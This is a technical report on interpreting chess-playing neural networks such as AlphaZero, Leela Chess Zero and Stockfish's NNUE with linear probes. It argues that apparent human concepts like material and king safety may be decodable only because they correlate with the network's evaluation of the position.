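# Separating human chess concepts from position value when probing chess networks

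## Chess networks, human concepts and probes

A chess network is a neural network, a function with many numbers that are adjusted during training. It takes a chess position and outputs an estimate of how the game will end, a probability for each possible move, or both. The strongest chess programs now rely on such networks. Nobody wrote down the knowledge inside them, so researchers train probes to find out what a network has learned. A probe is a small model that tries to predict something a chess player would recognise, such as material advantage or king safety, from the numbers the network computes between input and output. Probes often succeed, but their success is hard to interpret because material advantage and king safety also predict who wins, and training has already shaped the network to predict who wins.

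### What the networks learn to predict

The standard example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its network takes a position and returns a list of move probabilities, **p**, and a number, v, that estimates the result of the game for the side to move, counting a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. If that side would win 60% of games from a position, draw 30% and lose 10%, the expected result is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so v should be 0.5.

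AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, starting from random parameters. It picks its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that simulates many continuations and uses the network to evaluate the positions they reach. The search produces its own list of move probabilities, **π**, based on how often it tried each move. Once the game has ended with result z, training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce this quantity:

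l = (z − v)² − **π**·log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises the gap between the predicted and the actual result. Averaged over many games, that squared gap is smallest when v equals the mean result, so v settles near the expected result rather than at −1, 0 or +1. The term with **π** pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and c‖θ‖² keeps the parameters small. The formula has no term for pawns or kings, so if the network learns something like a concept of material, it does so because material helps to predict z or **π**.

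Both outputs come from largely the same computation. In the version of AlphaZero that McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, the position passes through 20 shared layers. Each layer computes 256 numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in all. The network then splits into a value head, which reduces layer 20's activations to v, and a policy head, which turns the same activations into scores for 73 types of move from every square. The shared layers and the value head together form a value network, and v is its evaluation of the position. The network could use a concept found in the shared layers to compute v, the move probabilities, or both.

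A program can play chess using only an evaluation, by trying each legal move and choosing the one that leaves the opponent with the lowest value. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament that included AlphaZero's value network and policy network, each playing without search. The value network reached 1992 on the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength, and the policy network reached 1777. With 400 search simulations per move, AlphaZero reached 2470.

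Three other networks come up repeatedly in this research, and they differ in what they learn from.

Leela Chess Zero builds on AlphaZero's method and also learns from self-play. One of its recent networks, BT4, is a transformer, the architecture behind language models. BT4 has 15 layers and processes the board as a sequence of 64 squares with 1,024 activations each, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), which analyses the network's policy output.

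Stockfish, the engine at the top of most independent rating lists, used a handwritten evaluation for years. Since version 12 it has had a small network called NNUE (the letters stand, in reverse, for "efficiently updatable neural network"). NNUE is shallow, and it outputs an evaluation but no move probabilities. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) probes only its input and first hidden layer, because after that the information is very compressed and passes through one of eight sub-networks, depending on how many pieces remain. As Ruoss and colleagues point out, NNUE's training targets were evaluations from an earlier Stockfish that relied on human chess heuristics. Human concepts could therefore enter NNUE through its training targets, which was not possible with AlphaZero.

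The last network is the one Ruoss and colleagues trained themselves, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays without search. Each of its 15.3 billion training examples consists of a position, a legal move and the win percentage that Stockfish 16 gave that move after 50 milliseconds of calculation. The network outputs a probability for each of 128 equal intervals between 0% and 100%, and the program plays the move with the highest expected win percentage. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. The network has no policy head and was not trained to predict the results of games. Because its input includes a move, its activations describe a position together with that move. When Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed this network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, they used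 the activations for the move it would have chosen.

### Turning chess ideas into labels

Training a probe requires knowing the concept's correct value for each position. McGrath and colleagues define a concept broadly, as any function that assigns a number to a position. For the bishop pair, the function returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 if not. They programmed 116 concepts of their own, many of them yes/no features like this one, such as whether the side to move is in check, can capture the enemy queen or has an isolated pawn. Their list also includes a material count, with 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

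Ideas such as king safety have no short definition, so for these the team used Stockfish 8, a version from before NNUE. Its handwritten evaluation consists of sub-scores that anyone can read separately.

| Sub-score | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Material | The pieces on the board, at values that change between middlegame and endgame |
| King safety | The number and type of pieces attacking squares around the king, and the pawns sheltering it |
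| Mobility | The number of squares the pieces attack |
| Threats | Undefended pieces, and pawns that can safely advance to attack something more valuable |
| Space | Safe squares for knights and bishops on the four central files |

Further sub-scores cover pawn structure, passed pawns, the balance between piece types (such as a bonus for the bishop pair) and the placement of each kind of piece. Stockfish adds the sub-scores to evaluate the position, and that total is also on the concept list. Most sub-scores have variants for each side and for the difference between them, with separate middlegame and endgame values and a blend of the two. Counting these variants, Stockfish 8 supplies 93 concepts. McGrath and colleagues concentrate on the blended differences because those are the values the engine's evaluation uses.

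The traditional unit is the centipawn, a hundredth of a pawn. A king safety difference of −80 means that Stockfish rates the side's king position as 0.8 of a pawn worse than the opponent's. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, newer versions scale the evaluation so that +1.00 corresponds to a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, so a centipawn in a recent version doesn't mean the same as one in Stockfish 8.

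Centipawns and expected results don't rise together in a straight line either. To get win percentages, Ruoss and colleagues used a standard conversion from Lichess:

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An advantage of 100 centipawns converts to 59%, 300 to 75%, and 900 (roughly a queen) to 96%. A second extra queen adds another 900 centipawns but less than four percentage points.

Labels of this kind reflect the opinions of the people who programmed them. The threats score, for example, combines whether a threat exists with a judgement of how much it matters, whereas whether a side has the bishop pair is a plain fact about the position. If a probe predicts the threats score badly, the network may be missing the threats, or it may weigh them differently from Stockfish 8. Pálsson and Björnsson found that NNUE's activations matched the handwritten king safety sub-score poorly,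 yet on inspection NNUE was better than the handwritten evaluation at telling real attacks on the king from harmless ones.

Some researchers use human labels instead. Lomasov and colleagues took theirs from the Strategic Test Suite, 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by strategic theme. But computed labels remain common. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) uses all 93 Stockfish concepts, and *Playing Dumb* (2026) trains probes for 172 yes/no concepts on Maia-2, a network that imitates human players of different strengths.

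### The linear probe

To probe a trained model, researchers record its internal activations on a set of inputs, then train a second model to predict some property of the inputs from those activations. Belinkov (2021) describes this method in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of its use on language models. McGrath and colleagues applied it to AlphaZero.

1. They took 100,000 human games from the ChessBase archive, removed duplicate positions, and sampled 100,000 positions for training the probe, 30,000 for choosing its settings and 30,000 for testing it.
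2. They ran each position through AlphaZero's network and recorded the 16,384 activations at one layer. The network itself stayed unchanged throughout.
3. They computed the concept's true value c for each position.
4. They fitted a probe that multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results.
5. They measured how well the probe predicted c on the test positions.

Written out, with z₁ to z₁₆₃₈₄ for the activations, the probe's prediction is

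ĉ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

and fitting means finding the weights w and the constant b that minimise

(1/N) Σ (ĉ − c)² + λ Σ |wᵢ| + λ|b|

where N is the number of training positions. The first sum is the average squared error. The rest is a sparsity penalty: every weight costs something in proportion to its size, so the fit sets most weights to exactly zero and keeps only those that earn their cost. The constant λ sets how steep that cost is. The team tried 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 and let the 30,000 validation positions decide.

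Without a penalty, a probe with 16,384 free weights could overfit its training positions. But the penalty can also make the probe miss information that is present. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined set of activations, one per square, each of which is active when the enemy queen can be captured on that square. Together these activations show whether the queen can be captured anywhere on the board. A sparse probe may keep only the squares where queens are captured most often and miss the rest, so a mediocre score does not prove that the information is absent.

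Keeping the probe linear is also a precaution. A more flexible probe might compute the concept from the locations of the pieces, and its success would then be very little evidence that AlphaZero represents the concept.

For yes/no concepts, the probe converts its weighted sum into a probability. The team balanced these datasets, half yes and half no, so random guessing would be right about half the time. They then rescaled accuracy linearly so that 50% scores 0, 75% scores 0.5 and 100% scores 1.

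For concepts with a range of values the score is r², the share of the concept's variance that the probe predicts:

r² = 1 − Σ (c − ĉ)² / Σ (c − c̄)²

Here c̄ is the concept's mean over the test positions. For example, if the material differences in four test positions are −3, −1, +1 and +3 pawns, their mean is 0 and their squared distances from it add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. If the probe predicts −3, 0, 0 and +3, it is off by one pawn in two positions, so its squared errors add up to 2 and r² = 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. A perfect probe would score 1, and a probe that always predicted the mean would score 0.

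The team trained a separate probe for every concept at every layer, and repeated this for copies of the network saved at different stages of training. The scores therefore show at which layer and stage of training a concept becomes decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it on positions not used to train the probe. Many concepts became decodable, as McGrath and colleagues (2022) also report in the journal version of the study.

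### One score, two possible networks

Belinkov stresses that a good probing score shows a correlation between a model's activations and a property, but not whether the model uses that property. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that with their own probing method, "we cannot tell if we are getting a confounder or the concept itself". In a chess network, the obvious confounder is the evaluation. This report calls it value confounding when a concept is decodable because it correlates with the evaluation, not because the network represents it separately.

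Suppose a probe predicts the material difference with an r² of 0.9, as in the example above. Two networks could produce this score. Network A computes the material difference and spreads it over so many activations that a sparse probe recovers most of it but not all. Network B adjusts each piece's contribution for its square and for the safety of the kings, then adds it straight into an estimate of the result, without computing a separate material total. Suppose its estimates for the four example positions are −0.6, 0, 0 and +0.6, where the zeros are positions in which something else makes up for the missing pawn. A probe that multiplies these estimates by 5 predicts −3, 0, 0 and +3, which also gives an r² of 0.9.

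Probes on the two networks give different predictions when a player has given up a rook for a winning attack. In such a position, the material difference is −5 and the expected result might be +0.9. Network A represents both values, so a probe that has found its material count will predict something near −5. Network B represents only the expected result, so the same kind of probe predicts a material *advantage* of 4.5 pawns. These positions are rare in ordinary games, so a probe on either network could still score 0.9 over 30,000 test positions.

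## How correlation with winning makes a concept decodable

The probe on Network B scored well because material usually correlates with winning. Probes on networks that compute far more than Network B can get equally misleading scores, sometimes because of the labels or the choice of positions. A toy model with two concepts shows how large the effect can be.

Let M be the material difference and K the difference in king safety, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose that they are independent and that the evaluation is

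V = 0.8M + 0.6K

The variance of V is then 0.8² + 0.6² = 1 as well.

### A layer that holds only the evaluation

If a layer holds V and nothing else, all a linear probe for material can do is multiply V by some number. The best choice is the covariance of M and V, which is 0.8. The probe's error is then

M − 0.8V = 0.36M − 0.48K

The variance of this error is 0.36² + 0.48² = 0.36, so r² = 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. A probe for king safety on the same layer multiplies V by 0.6 and gets an r² of 0.36. Both concepts look partly decodable, although the layer contains only V.

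Like the probe on Network B, this one fails when the two concepts favor opposite sides. With M = −2 and K = 3, V is 0.2 and the probe predicts a material difference of 0.16, a slight lead.

In real games the two concepts are probably correlated, because a player who is outplaying the opponent will often have both more material and the safer king. This correlation raises both r² scores. With a correlation of 0.5 between M and K, the same layer would give an r² of 0.82 for material and 0.68 for king safety.

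The same problem arises with yes/no labels. If M and K are independent and normally distributed, a probe that predicts "ahead in material" whenever V is positive will be right in 79.5% of positions, which is a score of 0.59 on the rescaled accuracy that McGrath and colleagues use.

### Rebuilding material from other features

Now suppose the layer holds V and K, but not M. Rearranging the formula for V gives

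M = 1.25V − 0.75K

This is a weighted sum of activations, which is what a linear probe computes, so the probe learns these weights and predicts material perfectly.

| What the layer holds | r² for material | r² for king safety |
|---|---|---|
| V | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| V and K | 1 | 1 |
| M and K | 1 | 1 |

The scores are the same whether or not the network has computed material. A layer with V and K represents material, as the combination with weights 1.25 and −0.75, only in the sense that it also represents M + K, M − 7K and every other weighted sum of V and K. A probe would find each of these with an r² of 1, so a perfect score gives no reason to single out material. There might be a reason if later layers use that particular combination, but a probe doesn't measure what later layers do.

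The sparsity penalty helps a little here. If the layer holds M as well as V and K, predicting material from M takes one weight of size 1, whereas predicting it from V and K takes two weights whose sizes add up to 2, so the penalty favors using M. But this advantage depends on the scale of the activations. If the network stores material as 0.1M, using it directly takes a weight of 10, and the probe will rebuild material from V and K instead, even though the layer contains a material feature. Rescaling all activations to the same variance before fitting would remove this particular problem.

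### Using the evaluation when the concept is there

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove a more surprising result about yes/no concepts. Even when a network represents a concept perfectly, a probe may put weight on the features the network uses for its main task. Their main interest is in removing concepts from text models, where a probe of this kind leads the removal method to damage the wrong features. The result itself, their Lemma 3.1, is about probes in general. It assumes the following:

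1. The activations are fixed and split cleanly into two groups. One group contains the concept's own features, meaning those that change when the concept changes in the input. The other contains the main-task features.
2. The concept's own features are enough for a linear classifier to label every training example correctly.
3. Consider the best classifier that uses only the concept's own features, and the training examples closest to its boundary. On those examples, the main-task features alone can also separate the two labels.
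4. The probe is a max-margin classifier, and the activations are centred on zero.

The lemma says that under these assumptions the trained probe will give the main-task features a weight other than zero.

A classifier's margin is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example, and a max-margin classifier makes this distance as large as possible. Under mild conditions, ordinary logistic regression approaches the max-margin solution if it is trained long enough on data that a linear boundary can separate.

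A chess example with two features shows the geometric reason for this result. Suppose a probe must classify which side is ahead in material, and the layer contains both the evaluation and the material difference in pawns. In the closest cases, a side is one pawn up or one pawn down. Suppose the evaluations there are +0.5 and −0.5 respectively. A probe that uses only material classifies every position correctly, with a margin of 1.

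Now tilt the boundary by a small angle θ, so that the probe computes

cos θ × material + sin θ × evaluation

For a side that is a pawn up, this is cos θ + 0.5 sin θ. For small angles, the tilt lowers the first term by about θ²/2 and raises the second by about 0.5θ. The increase is larger when θ is small enough, so some tilt always increases the margin. The best tilt gives the evaluation half as much weight as material and raises the margin from 1 to about 1.12. Positions that were further from the boundary still score well above this margin. For example, a side that is a rook up but has an evaluation of −0.9 gets a score of about 4.1.

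The probe's accuracy is 100% both before and after the tilt, so the tilt in the lemma cannot improve accuracy. Kumar and colleagues stress this because earlier critics of probing had argued that probes use correlated features when doing so improves accuracy.

The third assumption is a strong one for chess. If the example also included a position in which a side is a pawn up with an evaluation of −0.5, any tilt towards the evaluation would bring that position closer to the boundary, and the best probe would use material alone. Kumar and colleagues prove that when the concept has a single feature of its own, the assumption is necessary as well as sufficient. Positions where the side with an extra pawn stands worse are common in real games. But a real layer has thousands of activations the probe can use instead of one evaluation, which makes it much easier to find a combination that separates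 the closest cases.

The lemma also doesn't cover probes that predict a number, such as the material difference, by minimising squared error. If the layer contains M exactly, and on the same scale as V, a sparse probe of this type gives V no weight. If the layer's version of M is slightly noisy, the probe does use V. Suppose the layer holds V and a copy of M with added noise of variance 0.25. The noisy copy alone gives an r² of 0.80. The best probe gives it a weight of 0.59 and V a weight of 0.33, which raises r² to 0.85. I expect this to matter more in chess networks than the lemma itself, since few of their features are likely to match a human definition exactly.

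### Decoding a concept that the network lacks

Kumar and colleagues also tested what a probe detects when the concept is missing. In one of their main tasks, the model had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "no" or "never". They trained a model only on examples without negation words, so it had no reason to learn about negation. In a second, artificial task, the model had to detect number words, and the concept was sentence length.

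They then trained probes for the concept on datasets in which they controlled κ, the share of examples where the concept label and the main-task label agree. At κ = 0.5 the labels are unrelated, and at κ = 1 they always agree.

With κ = 0.5, the probes were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Their accuracy rose with κ, even though the models were the same. In similar runs on three collections of real text, accuracy was roughly proportional to κ. This is expected because, if the main-task label can be read perfectly from the activations, a probe that repeats that label will be right a fraction κ of the time. At κ = 0.8, it would be right 80% of the time without any information about the concept.

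When the representation did contain the concept, accuracy was about 94.5% at κ = 0.5 and increased with κ. So correlation can inflate the score of a concept that is present as well as create a score for one that is absent.

A model trained on only one value of a concept may still encode that concept. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which probes could predict a linguistic property that was useless for the model's task. The result at κ = 0.5 is therefore important, because it shows that a probe could not detect the concept in Kumar and colleagues' models once the correlation was gone.

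All of these experiments used text models, but the same arithmetic applies to chess. If the side with more material also has the better evaluation in 80% of positions, a probe that can read only the sign of the evaluation will get 80% of the material labels right. The correlation has a different cause in chess, though. Negation words go with contradictions because of how people wrote the dataset, whereas extra material helps a side win. A chess network therefore has a good reason to compute material, and it would be odd to assume by default that it doesn't. But this argument rests on the rules of chess, and the probe's score adds little to it unless the score is higher than the evaluation alone would produce.

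### Labels that already contain a judgement of value

Unlike the labels discussed so far, Stockfish 8's sub-scores, such as king safety, reflect a judgement about how much certain facts matter to the evaluation. For example, Stockfish blends middlegame and endgame values. If the penalty for an exposed king is 80 centipawns in the middlegame and zero in the endgame, it is 40 halfway between. The label halves even if the king and the pawns around it haven't moved, because the danger now matters less to the result.

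Labels of this kind can favour a network that represents only value. Take four equally common positions, one for each combination of one or three attackers near the king and a middlegame or an endgame. Let the label be the number of attackers in the middlegame and zero in the endgame, so its values are 1, 3, 0 and 0. One network might represent the number of attackers and the phase of the game as two separate features. These describe the situation well, but a linear probe can only add the features, not multiply them, so its r² is 0.83. A second network might represent only the damage to the side's winning chances, which is what the label measures, and its probe would have an r² of 1.

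A simpler problem is that Stockfish's evaluation is the sum of its sub-scores, so each sub-score is part of the number it might be confused with. It will correlate with the total unless the other sub-scores happen to cancel it out. Such labels are still useful, but a probe's high score on one of them is weaker evidence for a human concept than a high score on a plain fact like the bishop pair.

### Contrasting better play with worse play

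Another approach learns a concept from pairs of examples, without labels. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used it in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* to look for ideas in AlphaZero that human players don't have, and then tried to teach these ideas to grandmasters.

Their method represents a concept as a vector v with one weight per activation. When labels exist, they look for the vector with the smallest sum of absolute weights that satisfies

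v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

for all activations z⁺ from positions with the concept and z⁻ from positions without it. For an unknown concept there are no labels, so they use AlphaZero's search instead. The z⁺ come from the line of play that the search prefers, and the z⁻ from a line that it considers worse. The inequality has to hold at every depth, over lines of 5 or 10 half-moves.

AlphaZero presumably preferred the first line for a reason, which v should capture. But the search sometimes picks between two equally good lines more or less at random. To exclude these cases, Schut and colleagues require the lines' values to differ by at least 0.20, their visit counts to differ by at least 10%, or both.

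This filter is sensible, but it also ensures that the lines differ in AlphaZero's evaluation. Schut and colleagues built some vectors from every second position, where the same player is always to move, and others from all positions. In the first version, a vector that only reads out the evaluation would satisfy most of the inequalities and could pass as a concept. It would fail about half of them in the second version, because AlphaZero evaluates a position for the side to move, so along a line that is good for White the evaluation should be high on White's turns and low on Black's.

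Their first check tested the inequalities on examples not used to find the vectors. For themes from the Strategic Test Suite, whose vectors they also learned from better and worse lines, the inequalities held 92% of the time at the last shared layer. But the test examples were again better and worse lines, so a vector for the evaluation should pass too. The figure was also 92% at two layers inside the value head, which only computes v. This is what we would expect if the vectors mostly captured the evaluation, but it is not conclusive because those layers still contain other information. For example, vectors for the presence of a type of piece reached 98% and 95% there.

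The second check was to add a concept's vector to the activations and see whether AlphaZero's policy solved more puzzles on that theme. It often did, and vectors with better test scores helped more. However, solving a puzzle meant finding the best move, and a vector that represented "this is a good line" might also help with that.

The third check is more informative. Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions typical of a concept. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In another test, training on one concept helped more with concepts their analysis had identified as related than with unrelated ones. This would be hard to explain if every vector represented only the evaluation.

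So the vectors probably contain something more specific than the evaluation, but it is unclear how much. For the analysis of related concepts, the team dropped 580 of 1,371 concepts because their scores correlated above 0.99. Some of these may have been near-copies of one concept, and others may have shared a large evaluation component.

The correlation with winning matters little for the paper's main goal, because a lesson can be useful even if the concept it teaches is correlated with position value. Four grandmasters solved more puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions, improving by 6 to 42 percentage points. The correlation does matter for any claim that a particular vector represents a particular idea.

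### Why new test positions do not help

Testing a probe on unseen positions protects against overfitting, where the probe has memorised accidents of its training data, but not against value confounding, which is present in the unseen positions too. If material and evaluation have a correlation of 0.8 in the training games, they will have about the same correlation in other positions from the same archive, and the probe that reads V will get its r² of 0.64 again. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their held-out positions show that a confounder would carry over to new positions, but not whether there is one.

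A test set with a different correlation between M and K can expose the problem. The r² of the probe that predicts 0.8V falls from 0.64 to 0.36 on positions where the side with more material tends to have the less safe king, with a correlation of −0.8 between M and K. But the probe that rebuilds material from V and K still scores 1, because M = 1.25V − 0.75K is true in every position, so changing the test positions alone can't expose it.

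The kind of change also matters. Lomasov and colleagues trained probes on standard chess and tested them on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start of the game. For knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away), their sparse probe's accuracy fell from 83.60% to 72.36%. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than an abstract understanding of the concept.

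I don't think the drop shows this. A probe trained and tested only on Chess960 did no better on outposts, at 72.49%, so the difficulty is not specific to transferring from standard chess to Chess960. The Chess960 set also has only 40 positions per concept, and the experiment was not designed to detect value confounding. A strong knight presumably helps to win in Chess960 as it does in standard chess, so a probe that had learned to detect the evaluation could also do well on the new positions.

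## What the AlphaZero probe results can and cannot show

The question of whether probes find concepts or only the evaluation goes back to the AlphaZero study by McGrath and colleagues. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes that study as one of the first papers in chess interpretability. McGrath's team plotted each concept's probe scores by layer and by checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during its million training steps), and called the result a what-when-where plot. These plots are more useful than a single score because value confounding should produce a recognisable pattern in them.

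### The pattern an evaluation alone would leave

Suppose every layer holds an estimate of the evaluation and nothing else, and the estimate improves with depth. Let q be the r² with which a probe can predict the final evaluation from a given layer, and let ρ be the correlation between a concept and that evaluation. If the layer's estimate is related to the concept only through the evaluation, a probe for the concept will score

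r² = q × ρ²

In the toy model of the previous section, ρ was 0.8 for material and 0.6 for king safety. A layer with q = 0.5 would give scores of 0.32 and 0.18, and a layer with q = 0.9 would give 0.58 and 0.32. The ratio between the two scores is the same at both layers. So within one checkpoint, every concept's curve should be a scaled-down copy of the evaluation's curve, and no concept should fade while the evaluation stays decodable.

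Comparisons between checkpoints are less reliable because ρ changes as the network learns. Early in training, the network's evaluation may be little more than a rough piece count, which would correlate well with material and poorly with king safety.

### A shared rise

The r² of the probe for Stockfish 8's total score is low early in training, starts to climb after 16,000 steps, exceeds 0.75 by layer 10 at 64,000 steps, and levels off at around 128,000. The total score is an evaluation, so a network that represents only the evaluation would produce this result. So would a network that represents material, king safety and the other sub-scores separately, because a linear probe can add them to get the total.

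The figure still helps in judging the other scores. If layer 10 holds an estimate of the total with q = 0.75, a sub-score that correlates at 0.6 with the total will reach 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.27 even if the layer doesn't represent that sub-score separately.

Probe accuracy for many other concepts begins to rise at around 32,000 steps. The same timing would be expected if the probes were picking up only the network's evaluation of the position, because AlphaZero's judgement improved sharply at about that time. The 32,000-step version won all 100 of its games against the 16,000-step version. But a network that had just learned about king safety would also play better, so the timing fits both explanations.

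The probes' failures are also consistent with both a layer that encodes human concepts and one that encodes only the evaluation. Probes did poorly on several pawn concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. McGrath and colleagues suspect the sparsity penalty, since there are more pawns than other pieces and a sparse probe may miss many of them. But probes would also do poorly on a layer that encoded only the evaluation if these pawn counts are only weakly related to who is winning.

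The curves over depth are more informative. Most rise quickly through the early layers and stay flat from about layer 10. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later layers are used to choose moves or compute features outside their list of concepts. However, the curve for whether the opponent threatens mate in one keeps rising throughout the network, while the total score is most decodable at layer 10.

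This breaks the scaled-copy pattern but isn't decisive, because Stockfish's total is only a stand-in for AlphaZero's own evaluation. That evaluation may keep improving after layer 10 in ways the total doesn't capture, and accounting for mate threats could well be part of the improvement. A curve showing how well a probe can predict v itself at each layer would be a better comparison.

A smaller replication has the same ambiguity. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained agents by self-play on 4×5 and 6×6 boards. On the 4×5 board, probes could decode material advantage first, then threats to the opponent's queen after roughly 30 training iterations and mating attacks after roughly 50. They suggest that material appears early because it is a simple and highly predictive sign of who will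 win. For the same reason, a probe could find material in an agent that had learned only to predict the winner.

### Two labels called material

The preprint states that the material difference becomes predictable only after training and gets more predictable with depth. This seems to contradict its remark that "piece count difference" peaks at an early layer and then drops dramatically.

The figures and appendix mostly resolve this. The plot cited for the drop shows Stockfish's material score in middlegame units, which includes terms that depend on the position and so isn't a plain piece count. The appendix lists the plain material count as a separate concept. So the plain count rises with depth, while Stockfish's version peaks early and falls. The wording is still confusing, because saying that the rise holds "even for" the plain count implies that it also holds for Stockfish's version.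 The journal version doesn't clear this up, since two different panels are captioned "material score", and one of them has the description that the preprint gave to imbalance, Stockfish's score for the balance between piece types.

A probe can predict each side's material almost perfectly at every layer, including the input, and at every stage of training. The plain material difference is just one count minus the other, so it should be equally easy to predict, but the probe does worse on it. McGrath and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which makes the probe use only part of the input.

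A made-up example shows how this could happen. Both sides lose pieces as a game goes on, so each side's count varies a lot, while the difference between the counts stays small. Suppose each count has a variance of 100 and the difference has a variance of 4. If a sparse probe predicts each count with an error variance of 2, its r² is 0.98 for both. But if the two errors are independent, the difference between the predictions has an error variance of 4. This equals the variance of the true difference, so the r² for the difference is 0.

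The team conclude that later layers encode the material difference compactly, and that the probe uses "a specific evaluation of material" there instead of the pieces' locations. The compact quantity could also be the evaluation of the whole position. A network that computed only an evaluation would make the material difference easier to decode with depth and training, for the same reason it would make king safety easier to decode. We therefore can't tell from the rise in decodability which of the two quantities the probe has found.

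The probe results for each side's piece counts show that AlphaZero's layers hold more than the evaluation. The evaluation depends on which side has more pieces, so it would be a poor guide to how many White has left. The extra information isn't surprising, because each layer adds its output to the activations it receives, which lets information about the pieces carry through the network. The policy head also needs information about where the pieces are. It is still unclear whether the score for a particular concept comes from the evaluation.

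### Concepts that fade before the output

In well-trained versions of AlphaZero, the probe scores for threats, imbalance and Stockfish's material peak at an early layer and then fall. This is the study's strongest evidence against value confounding. The value head computes v from layer 20, so the information it uses must still be available there. If the probe for threats had relied on the evaluation, its score should not have fallen.

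Suppose the score for threats is 0.6 at layer 5 and 0.2 at layer 20. The layer-20 probe could use the evaluation and still scored only 0.2. Unless the network's evaluation at layer 5 is more closely related to threats than its final evaluation, a probe that read only the layer-5 evaluation would also score at most 0.2, so something other than the evaluation must account for the rest of the 0.6.

That condition could fail. The early layers might hold a crude evaluation that resembles Stockfish 8's handwritten one, which the later layers refine into something different. But then probes should recover Stockfish's total score less accurately in the later layers, as they do its parts, and McGrath and colleagues don't list the total score among the concepts that show this decline. The argument also has a technical gap. The value head sets negative numbers to zero partway through its calculation,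 so v isn't an exact weighted sum of layer 20's activations, and a linear probe may not recover all of it.

Even if the argument holds, it doesn't show that the early layers represent a human concept. Imbalance depends on which pieces are on the board, so an early-layer probe may be using slightly processed piece counts.

It is also hard to say what happens to the information afterwards. The team suggest that the network either uses it and then discards it, or re-encodes it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Pálsson and Björnsson gave a clear example of re-encoding in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024). They trained an autoencoder, a type of neural network, to compress a chess position from 768 numbers into 32 and then reconstruct it. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers got worse at telling whether White had a queen. Yet the probe's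 accuracy on the reconstructed position was rising or already at 100%, so the 32 numbers must have contained the answer. A small neural network used as the probe tracked the information more faithfully.

The same thing could be happening in AlphaZero's late layers. A falling linear probe score is good evidence that the probe isn't just picking up a linearly available evaluation, but it does little to show that the network no longer represents the concept.

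### Where the total-score probe goes wrong

McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. They used layer 10 of the fully trained network, where the probe is most accurate, and took the worst 0.05% of the test set, about 15 positions. In 12 of these, the probe's score favoured White more than Stockfish's did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. They say this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried.

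The explanation is that the two engines divide work differently between search and evaluation. Stockfish 8's total describes the current position. If a queen is about to be captured, the search will find the capture, so the evaluation formula doesn't have to account for it, as Mini (2022), in *[ASoT] Natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, also points out. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for the next capture.

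We would expect these errors if the total-score probe were picking up AlphaZero's evaluation instead of Stockfish's. The two evaluations usually agree, and they differ most when a queen is about to be captured. Alternatively, the probe may combine real components of Stockfish's score with whether the side to move can capture the enemy queen, a feature that a separate probe detects with high accuracy. In either case, the probe has learned to predict Stockfish's score using information that isn't part of that score.

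This hardly matters for the total score, because that label is itself an evaluation. The same analysis would be more revealing for material, but the team did it only for the total score. Suppose White's queen has just taken Black's, and Black is about to recapture. White is 9 points ahead in material, but the expected result has barely changed. A probe that reads a piece count should predict an advantage of about 9, and one that reads the evaluation should predict something near zero. Sorting a material probe's errors by whether an exchange is in progress would therefore help to tell the two apart.

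### Predicting the evaluation from the concepts

The probes leave open how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's output, so the team also ran a regression in the opposite direction. It ignores the activations and predicts v from the concept labels:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, which is the range of v, and the value head also ends with tanh. The fitted weights minimise the average absolute difference between v̂ and v over 100,000 positions.

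In one version, the concepts are the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and the fit uses only positions where at least one difference isn't zero. If the weight for a pawn were 0.25 and the weight for a queen nine times that, being a pawn up would give v̂ = 0.24 and being a queen up would give 0.98. Dividing every weight by the pawn's weight gives the value of each piece in pawns. After 128,000 training steps, these values are close to the ones beginners learn, which Mini summarises as roughly 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn.

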